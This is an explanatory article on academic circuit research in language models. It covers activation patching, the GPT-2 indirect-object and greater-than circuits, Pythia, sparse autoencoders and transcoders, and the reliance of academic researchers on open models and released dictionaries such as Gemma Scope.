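# Dependence of academic circuit research on small open models and released dictionaries

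## What circuit research studies and why it needs open models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look at the numbers a network produces on the way to an answer and try to work out what its parts do. Much of their work on language models is finding circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out one identifiable task, such as recalling the city in which a monument stands.

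To find a circuit, a researcher has to record and change numbers in the middle of a model's computation. An AI company's staff can do this with any model the company owns. Academics can do it only with models whose trained parameters they can download, and they have mostly worked on small ones: GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Llama and, more recently, Qwen. Many also rely on feature dictionaries, which break a model's internal numbers into more readable parts. They often use dictionaries trained by others, especially Google DeepMind.

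### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, while Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has 126, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one point inside it for one piece of text.

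Almost every current language model is a transformer, and each layer of a transformer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head takes information from the positions of earlier tokens and carries it to the current one. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original size. The numbers in the middle of the MLP are its neurons. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds to it, so that for every token

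vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because the stream does no processing itself and every layer takes input from it and adds output to it. The stream is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands wide in large ones. Researchers usually read a layer's activations at the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream.

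After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, each score is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) breaks this sum into contributions from each head, each MLP and the original token. This makes it reasonable to ask which parts of a model pushed it towards "Rome", but the sum alone does not explain the answer, because each contribution still depends on what earlier layers added to the stream.

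### Finding a circuit by patching

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a part of a model's computational graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and the edges are the paths that carry information between them. The standard way to find a circuit is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from another.

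*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing the output of one component, say the MLP in layer 10, with the saved Louvre version. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. If nothing changes, the information probably travels by another route. Because the two prompts share their language, grammar and subject, the test picks out the parts that deal with the landmark rather than those that deal with English.

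The researcher repeats this for every component and keeps the ones that matter. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so testing the heads alone takes 144 runs for each pair of prompts. Larger models take many more, though faster approximations exist. To confirm the result, the researcher patches everything outside the suspected circuit at once and checks that the model can still do the task. The best-known circuit found this way, in GPT-2, picks the indirect object of a sentence.

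The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying an activation from a working run into a broken one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the broken run into the working one tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which turns the combination into "Prize". The broken run uses random words. Corrupting either one spoils the answer, so the necessity test finds both the head and the neuron. The sufficiency test finds only the neuron, because repairing the head does nothing while the word "Peace" is still missing.

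The necessity test fails when two components duplicate each other, because if either is broken, the other still performs the same function. Real models contain such duplicates, such as backup heads that become active only when another head stops working. In one measurement, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect.

Patching results also hold only for the kind of prompt the researcher tried, and patching one site at a time can miss effects that depend on several sites together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that, in one idealised case, this method cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of a class of possible interactions between two sites, and 71.4% for interactions between five. A published circuit is therefore a tested hypothesis about a model on certain inputs, and some circuits have been tested much more thoroughly than others.

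### From neurons to features

Heads and MLPs are coarse units. Neurons are finer, but most are hard to interpret. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

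The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in very small networks. On this account, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and these directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference because only a few concepts are present in any one piece of text.

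Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and it cannot fully explain why single neurons respond to several different inputs. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which such mixing improves predictions without superposition. A single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise faces three equally likely tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the model always faces two equally likely tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron.

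If concepts correspond to directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. A direction that appears to stand for one concept is a feature, and the most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, its dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which introduced Google DeepMind's free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, give the equations. For an activation x, the encoder computes a list f of feature strengths, and the decoder uses them to build a reconstruction x̂:

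f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f is much longer than x. The function σ sets negative and small values to zero, so most features are off at any moment. The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of nonzero features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Earlier SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, used the sum of the feature strengths instead of the count, because ordinary training methods need a gradient and a count does not provide a useful one. Penalizing the sum also makes every feature look weaker than it is.

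A toy example shows why this can work and when it fails. Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder measures how far x extends along each direction and sets negative results to zero, and λ is 0.1. For x = (2, 0), the measurements are 2, −1 and −1, so f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0), which matches x exactly. One feature is active and the loss is 0.1. Two dimensions can therefore represent three concepts, provided only one appears at a time.

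Now suppose two features are active together, so that x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87). The measurements are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The encoder gives the first feature a value of 1.5 instead of 2, and the second a value of 0 instead of 1. The decoder then returns (1.5, 0), and the squared error is 0.75, for a loss of 0.85. An encoder that recovered both features would have had a loss of 0.2. Training on billions of activations moves the weights towards better solutions, but some error always remains.

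Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues split the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, and the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries have about a million. The features come without names, so researchers, or language models they use, name each one by reading the passages in which it is most active and guessing what those passages have in common. Barez and colleagues hold that a plausible name is not enough, and that raising or lowering a real feature should also change the model's behaviour in the way the name implies.

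### What a dictionary leaves out

The difference x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture. Researchers commonly judge an SAE by two measures. The first is the average number of active features per token, where fewer is better. The second is how much the model's prediction error rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Researchers can nearly always improve one measure by worsening the other, so they compare whole trade-off curves. Neither measure tests whether the features mean what their labels suggest, and Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

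SAEs can leave a large part of a model's activations unexplained. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a test in which OpenAI staff inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Nobody outside the company could repeat the test. Sharkey and colleagues also report that much of the error is predictable from the original activation, which suggests that SAEs systematically miss some kinds of structure. Many studies add the error back as an "error node", which keeps the model's behaviour intact but doesn't explain what the node contains.

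SAEs have another limitation for circuit research. They show which features are present at a site, but an MLP stands between one layer's features and the next, and tracing a path through thousands of its neurons is impractical. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tackled this with transcoders. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and imitates the MLP's output, again with few active features. Put in the MLP's place, it makes the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one a simple product:

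contribution = (strength of the earlier feature) × (d_earlier · e_later)

Here d_earlier is the direction that the earlier feature adds to the residual stream, and e_later is the direction to which the later feature responds. Only the strength depends on the prompt. The other factor is fixed once training ends and describes the general connection between the two features. A researcher can start from one late feature, keep only its largest contributors, and repeat the step for each of those. The result is an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. A circuit in the older sense should account for a task across many prompts. An attribution graph also describes the model with transcoders in it, so it is accurate only to the extent that the transcoders imitate the parts they replace. Dunefsky and colleagues built their transcoders for GPT-2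 and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on the smaller Pythia model, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

All of these methods need access to activations. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers with that access can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input. How much of this an outsider can do depends on what the model's owner has released.

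| Kind of model | What outsiders get | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | Text replies, and in some cases the probabilities of the words in them | Test behaviour from outside |
| Open-weight, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen | The trained parameters, and the code needed to run the model | Also patch activations, train SAEs and transcoders, and draw attribution graphs |
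| Fully open, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM | Also the training data, the training code and copies saved during training | Also study when a circuit forms and which data gave rise to it |

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, asked which conclusions each level of openness can support. They found closed models generally unsuitable for interpretability research and for most evaluation and comparison of models. They concluded that closed models cannot support mechanistic work and that open-weight models can do so only "sometimes", because some questions also require the training data or code.

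Circuit research on a closed model is impossible almost by definition, since researchers cannot patch activations they cannot access. Michaelov and colleagues give reasons to distrust attempts to infer a closed model's workings from its answers instead. Companies change their models, sometimes without notice. When researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, scores shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 releases, and the GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available to check. Commercial products also add hidden instructions, filters and tools such as web search to the language model, so an outsider cannot tell which part produced a given answer. Finally, text replies reveal little about which other outputs were nearly as probable. An academic who finds a circuit in a small open model therefore has no dependable way to check, even indirectly, whether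 a closed model works the same way.

One objection to studying open models is that closed models may be the only ones with the abilities worth explaining. Michaelov and colleagues reply that reported performance is a poor reason to choose a closed model, because outsiders cannot verify what produced it, though they accept closed models as proof that a system can have a given ability. This is sound advice for choosing a model for an experiment, but researchers who want to understand the closed systems themselves still have to hope that the open ones resemble them.

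Cost remains a problem even when weights are open. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, and training SAEs for all its layers costs far more than most university groups can pay. Shared services help with the hardware. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research facility, hosts open-weight models and lets researchers read and alter activations remotely. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, used it to build a browser tool that lets people with no background in machine learning patch a model by dragging one cell of a grid onto another. Such a service can widen access to a model only after its owner has released the weights.

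Academic circuit research therefore depends on which models and dictionaries others release, and which of those researchers have the resources to use. This dependence raises three questions. How concentrated has the work become on a few models and dictionaries? Do the circuits and features found in them also exist in other models, including the much larger closed ones? And how far do the companies that release the models and dictionaries determine, intentionally or not, what academics study?

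## 2019 to 2023: how GPT-2 and Pythia became the standard test models

GPT-2 small became the usual subject of circuit research partly by accident. OpenAI had not designed it for interpretability, but released it first because it was least worried about misuse of the smallest version. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model and released "a much smaller model" with 124 million parameters (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It added a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, while partner institutions studied the risks. The staged release ended with the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

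Researchers kept using GPT-2 small after the larger versions came out because circuit research requires running a model many times. Patching needs a separate run for every component, and a study may repeat those runs over hundreds of prompts. At four bytes per parameter, the model takes up about half a gigabyte, so an ordinary laptop can run these experiments.

Neel Nanda made this work even easier with TransformerLens, a free library for studying the internals of "GPT-2 Style" models, which he wrote after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He had found that public tools could run or train models but did little to help anyone examine them, and he took much of the design from Garcon, Anthropic's own tool. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* explains that the library puts a "hook point" at every activation, where a user's function can read or replace the value before the model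 continues. Users can then save activations from one prompt and patch them into another with a few lines of code. TransformerLens can now load more than 9,000 models, but the first example in its documentation still runs GPT-2 small on an ordinary processor. Nanda also tells newcomers in the documentation that the field doesn't require large models or much computing power.

### The indirect-object circuit

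A result from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, established GPT-2 small's place in the field. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how the model completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". Few such explanations existed. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called this one "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model.

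Wang and colleagues chose the task because it occurs in natural language and a simple procedure solves it. The procedure is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name had the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences.

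To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component, so a large effect doesn't show which route the information took. Path patching changes the output along only one chosen route, such as the direct one from the head to the final scores. The replacement activations came from sentences with three different names, in which no name is the obvious answer. Starting at the output, they found three heads that directly raised the score gap. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced those three, and continued back towards the names themselves. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads and grouped them into seven classes.

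| Class of head | What it does in the sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", produce the same signal by way of the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the final "to", pick up this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
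| Name movers | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Write in the opposite direction, which lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

Separate experiments support most of these descriptions. On average, the name movers directed 59% of their attention to the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover that attended fully to one name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads mainly signal the position of the first "John" in the sentence, and secondarily the name itself. The purpose of the negative name movers is less certain. Wang and colleagues speculate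 that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty for its mistakes.

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers at once, the score gap fell by only 5%. To their surprise, other heads, the backup name movers, had compensated. They picked out the eight with the strongest effect and guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favours redundancy.

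### How Wang and colleagues checked the circuit

Because of this redundancy, a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still omit much of what produces it. Wang and colleagues therefore set three tests. In each, they switched a component off by replacing its activation with the average over sentences that each contain three different names. Here M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F is the average score gap.

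Faithfulness compares F(C) with F(M). With everything outside the circuit switched off, the gap was 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set K of components in the circuit, this difference should be small:

incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task, and a researcher has found only one, C. C passes the faithfulness test. But if K is all of C, removing K leaves nothing of C, while the model still succeeds through the undiscovered copy, so the difference in performance is large.

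Even counting only whole heads, the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and entire classes of heads, and found only small differences. They then ran a greedy search, which built K one component at a time to make the difference as large as possible. It found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the full score gap, so the circuit fails the hardest version of the test. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them.

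Minimality asks whether every component is needed. Each one passed, though some changed the score gap by only about 1% of its original size.

Faithfulness alone is a poor guide to whether a circuit is complete. A cruder circuit, which omitted the backup and negative name movers and had fewer of the supporting heads, came within 0.1 of the model's score gap, while the full circuit came within only 0.46. Yet tests with random sets of heads were enough to show that the cruder circuit was incomplete.

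Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted "Mary had a good day" between a sentence introducing John and Mary and one in which John gives a bottle of milk. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that somebody could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

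The explanation also leaves out the MLPs. Switching off any single MLP after the first hurt performance only slightly, but switching off all of them made the task impossible. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role to later work.

### How each circuit became a test for the next method

The next well-known circuit in GPT-2 small included MLPs. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. GPT-2 small gave valid years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones. Attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in four late layers raise the scores of later years. When the rest of the model ran on a start year of "01", this circuit preserved 89.5% of the original performance. In one of the four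 layers, ten of the 3,072 neurons together perform a rough version of the comparison, though no single neuron makes it alone.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching, and tested it by treating both circuits as correct answers. ACDC starts with every connection in the model and works backwards from the output. At each connection it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt, and if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold, it permanently deletes the connection. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand, and it recovered all five types of component.

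The algorithm had more trouble with the indirect-object task. When it aimed to preserve the score gap, it missed the negative name movers, since removing a harmful head improves the score. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the hand-made circuits probably contain unnecessary connections and lack some important ones, so an algorithm would be penalized for finding a real component that the hand-made circuit lacks. The reported number of heads also varies, with the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* giving 28 instead of 26. Conmy and colleagues had more reliable reference circuits for two toy transformers, which a program had compiled to carry out a known algorithm, but such models were not trained on text.

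In 2025, Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders, which extend the transcoder by using the input to one layer's MLP to predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested them on GPT-2 small and the greater-than task, because researchers already knew the circuit and it relied on MLPs. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a partial match. Starting from a single prompt about a war that began in 1711, the method found features that promote later years, without the laborious patching of the original study. But some of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the start year, so one could promote 62 even when the start year ended in 90. Another responded only when the start year ended in 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was most active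 in phrases such as "pros and cons".

These oddities may be flaws in the transcoders or parts of the computation that Hanna and colleagues missed. Goodfire suggests that using one prompt may have let in irrelevant features, and that scoring each feature in isolation may be misleading. Researchers can use a known answer to confirm a new method where the two agree, but where they differ, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong.

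Researchers were still using GPT-2 small as a test model in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies sparse features to GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a study of when patching methods mislead, uses GPT-2 small for its main runs. Its exploratory comparison of two Qwen models used 300 interventions, while its additional GPT-2 runs used 3,000.

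### What Pythia added

GPT-2 has serious gaps as a research subject because OpenAI released only four finished models, without the training text or any copies saved during training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a set of models to fill these gaps. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained 16 models, two of each size, one on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate passages.

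Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, for each model. One is the untrained model, ten come from the first 512 steps, when a model changes fastest, and the rest were saved every thousand steps. Among the comparable model families that Biderman and colleagues surveyed, the next highest number of checkpoints was 30. Biderman and colleagues also published a tool that reconstructs which passages a model was trained on at each step.

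This design rules out several rival explanations for differences between models. If an attention head appears in the 410-million-parameter model but not in the 160-million one, different training data cannot be the reason. If it appears between two checkpoints, a researcher can look up the data used for training in between. To allow such comparisons, Biderman and colleagues used the same layout at every size, even where common advice was against it and they expected some loss of performance. They also used separate matrices for embedding input tokens and predicting output tokens, because earlier work suggested that this makes models easier to interpret.

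A case study in the Pythia paper tested whether models do better on questions whose terms occur often in the training text. After 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, such a link appeared in the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters but was largely absent from the smaller ones, so a study of a single small model could have missed it. This result concerns behaviour, but the same approach also works for circuits. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the algorithm behind a task tends to persist during training even when different heads come to carry it out.

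Pythia also shows that academics need not rely on company releases, because a non-profit group can build models to suit scientific questions. This independence was only partial, since the company Stability AI supplied the computing power. EleutherAI did not aim to match the best models of the day, and Pythia consists of base models trained mostly on English text.

### Arguments for and against a shared subject

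Researchers who study the same model can build on each other's results. Conmy and colleagues could test an algorithm against the indirect-object circuit only because Wang and colleagues had already found it, and both teams' results concern exactly the same weights. Results on GPT-2 small are also easy to replicate. The TransformerLens demonstration notebook, which a student can run in a web browser, patches the model's residual stream at every layer and position on a sentence about John and Mary. The decisive information stays at the repeated name until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the end, the same layers where Wang and colleagues located the S-inhibition heads.

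Many students first encounter circuit research through GPT-2. The TransformerLens documentation recommends a tutorial that replicates the indirect-object circuit. *Circuit Discovery*, a course page from David Bau's research group, teaches the same circuit, and Riemenschneider (2024) devoted a Heidelberg University lecture, *GPT-2 small*, to the model. These materials give newcomers a common background and a reason to start their own projects with GPT-2.

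The main objection is that GPT-2 small limits which tasks researchers can study. Hanna and colleagues call its size "ideal for low-level study" but had to "craft a simple task" because the model is weak at mathematics. They also excluded years that GPT-2 treats as one token, which would not fit the template. The model soon fails outside that template. Given a war that *ended* in a certain year and asked when it started, it uses the same circuit and still predicts a later year. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats 32. Wang and colleagues picked a task with a procedure that people could easily understand. The best-known circuits are therefore a biased sample, drawn from tasks that a weak model can do and that researchers had reason to think they could explain. Their tidiness is poor evidence that circuits in general are tidy.

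Researchers can also overfit a method to the model they develop it on. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC's results depended heavily on the choice of threshold, measure and corrupted prompts. A researcher who picks the settings that best recover a known GPT-2 circuit cannot be sure they suit another model, where there is no known circuit to check the results against.

Researchers have begun to use AI agents to find circuits, but the indirect-object circuit is now so well known that it has become a less reliable test for them. In a response printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit's name movers and S-inhibition heads from memory and listed specific heads from the literature, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. An agent that reports the right heads may have remembered them instead of discovering them.

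### Is GPT-2 a laboratory mouse?

Wang and colleagues ended their paper by comparing GPT-2 small to model organisms in biology, which scientists study to learn things that hold beyond one species. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) goes further and likens GPT-2 small models to "guinea pigs or white mice". Wang and Ma were studying language learning rather than circuits. They trained new models of GPT-2 small's design on ordinary English and on two artificial versions of it. One version reversed every sentence, and the other put "not" at the start or end of a sentence depending on whether the sentence had an even or odd number of words.

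Wang and Ma argue that GPT-2 is open and easy to control, and that experiments on it transfer easily to most language models. They also argue that its weakness is useful, because a far more powerful model might learn an impossible language by memorizing it, which would make the result less clear. These two claims are in tension, because if a stronger model would behave differently, the finding doesn't transfer. They did not test any larger transformers.

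In Wang and Ma's experiments, the "not" rule nearly doubled the final prediction error on 10,000 simple sentences, from 0.83 to 1.63. The effect vanished on a more varied collection of about 100 million words, where the error was 2.81 for ordinary English and 2.73 for the artificial version. They trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of this. Still, a finding that can disappear when the training text changes may not hold in a different model.

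In circuit research, GPT-2 resembles a laboratory strain of mouse in some respects. It is cheap, standard and well documented, and it allows far more control than any animal, since a researcher can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly. But a mouse study uses many mice, whereas every download of GPT-2 small is the same trained network. However many papers study it, they cannot show whether a second network, trained from different starting values, would contain the same attention heads. Pythia's range of sizes reduces this problem but does not remove it.

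Biologists have reason to expect similar organs in mice and people because the two share ancestors. Similar circuits in GPT-2 and a newer model are plausible because both share a general design and the task of predicting text, but one does not descend from the other. A drug that works in mice must also go through trials in people, whereas only the owner of a closed model can check whether it contains a circuit found in GPT-2.

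Wang and colleagues also briefly checked GPT-2 medium, the next size up, with 355 million parameters. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads directly affected the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name.

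## 2024 and 2025: companies release ready-made dictionaries and tools

The first sparse autoencoders for language models were small enough for one researcher to train. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to small Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published a study of a one-layer transformer, with a web page where anyone could browse its features.

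In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI began building dictionaries for their own commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described dictionaries for a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest of which had 34 million features. OpenAI followed in June with a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Both companies published their methods and let outsiders browse a selection of features, but they did not release the models or these dictionaries. OpenAI did release its training code and a set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small.

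Publishing the Claude and GPT-4 dictionaries would have helped outsiders very little, because they could not record the activations that a dictionary takes as input. Academics could read about features in a capable model, but could not check the labels, patch the features or look for new ones. The companies' studies also covered only a single layer, which is enough to find features but not to follow a computation from one layer to the next.

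### What Gemma Scope contains

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope on July 31, 2024. It covers Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues said they hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research".

The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many of these probably overlap. Most of the SAEs form a regular grid, with two dictionary sizes at each of three sites (attention output, MLP output and residual stream) in every layer:

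Gemma 2 2B: 26 layers × 3 sites × 2 sizes = 156 SAEs

Gemma 2 9B: 42 layers × 3 sites × 2 sizes = 252 SAEs

The rest serve special purposes. One series, for example, covers the same layer with dictionaries of increasing size, so that researchers can watch a broad feature in a small dictionary split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Each SAE also comes in several versions, which differ in how heavily training penalized active features. Nobody knows the best balance between few active features and accurate reconstruction, so users need several versions to check whether a result depends on that balance. The release has over 2,000 SAEs, counting all versions.

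Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer to make circuit analysis possible in larger models. They released the SAEs under a permissive licence, which lets anyone use and adapt them if they give credit. Gemma 2 itself has a separate licence from Google.

Users still cannot change the text a released dictionary was trained on. Google trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on text similar to the pretraining data of the first Gemma models, which it has not published. Among the sources in a public text collection, the SAEs performed worst on Europarl, a multilingual set of European Parliament proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too little text in languages other than English. A researcher who uses Gemma Scope to study how the model handles Finnish may therefore miss features of the model that the dictionary lacks.

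### What the dictionaries cost

SAEs are simple networks, but training them takes a huge amount of data. Each Gemma Scope SAE learned from 4 to 16 billion tokens, and most of them from 4 or 8 billion. For every token, the model produces one activation at each site. In the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, an activation has 3,584 numbers, which Lieberum and colleagues stored at four bytes each. For one site in one layer, the storage needed is

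8,000,000,000 tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes ≈ 104 tebibytes

Storing activations from 8 billion tokens for every site and layer of the 2B and 9B models takes about 17 pebibytes. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, enough to fill roughly a thousand 22-terabyte hard drives. Lieberum and colleagues kept the activations instead of recomputing them for each new SAE because they calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. The storage also had to be fast, since training a single SAE on the 9B model without delays meant reading more than a gibibyte per second.

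The SAEs are large too. One with 131,072 features on the same site needs an encoder and a decoder, each with 3,584 numbers per feature:

2 × 131,072 × 3,584 ≈ 0.94 billion parameters

This is over seven times the size of GPT-2 small, for a dictionary that describes one site in one layer of another model.

Lieberum and colleagues put the total computation at over 20% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Converting this into GPU time requires some assumptions. OpenAI estimated GPT-3's training at about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, so a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²². An Nvidia A100, a common GPU in university clusters, can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, and a well-run training job might reach 40% of that speed. The total is then

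6.3 × 10²² ÷ (0.4 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 5 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 140,000 GPU-hours

A server with eight A100s would take about two years. At an assumed rent of two dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost about $280,000 before storage and salaries. Google's announcement gives a second figure that supports this estimate, putting the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. That model has about 9.2 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 15% comes to 6.6 × 10²² operations.

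A single dictionary is far cheaper. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, for an SAE with 131,072 features. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. On the A100 assumptions above, training would take about 100 GPU-hours, and running Gemma 2 9B as far as its middle layer to collect the activations would take about 160 more. The total is around $500, which many university groups can afford. They usually cannot afford several versions of a dictionary for every layer, plus the failed attempts that precede a good one. This limits circuit research most, because tracing a computation requires dictionaries for all layers, while a study of one concept may need only one.

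### What the first release allowed researchers to trace

Gemma Scope's coverage is uneven. For the 27B model, it has residual-stream SAEs at only three of 46 layers. A researcher can look for a concept at those three layers but cannot see which components in between produced it. The 9B chat model also has SAEs at only three layers, even though people mostly use chat models.

SAEs trained on the base model can partly fill the second gap. When Lieberum and colleagues inserted SAEs from the 9B base model into the 9B chat model, the chat model's predictions suffered only slightly more than with SAEs made for it, but the base SAEs reconstructed its activations noticeably worse. They suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, base SAEs are good enough for many purposes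 but could miss the features that distinguish a chat model, including some important for safety.

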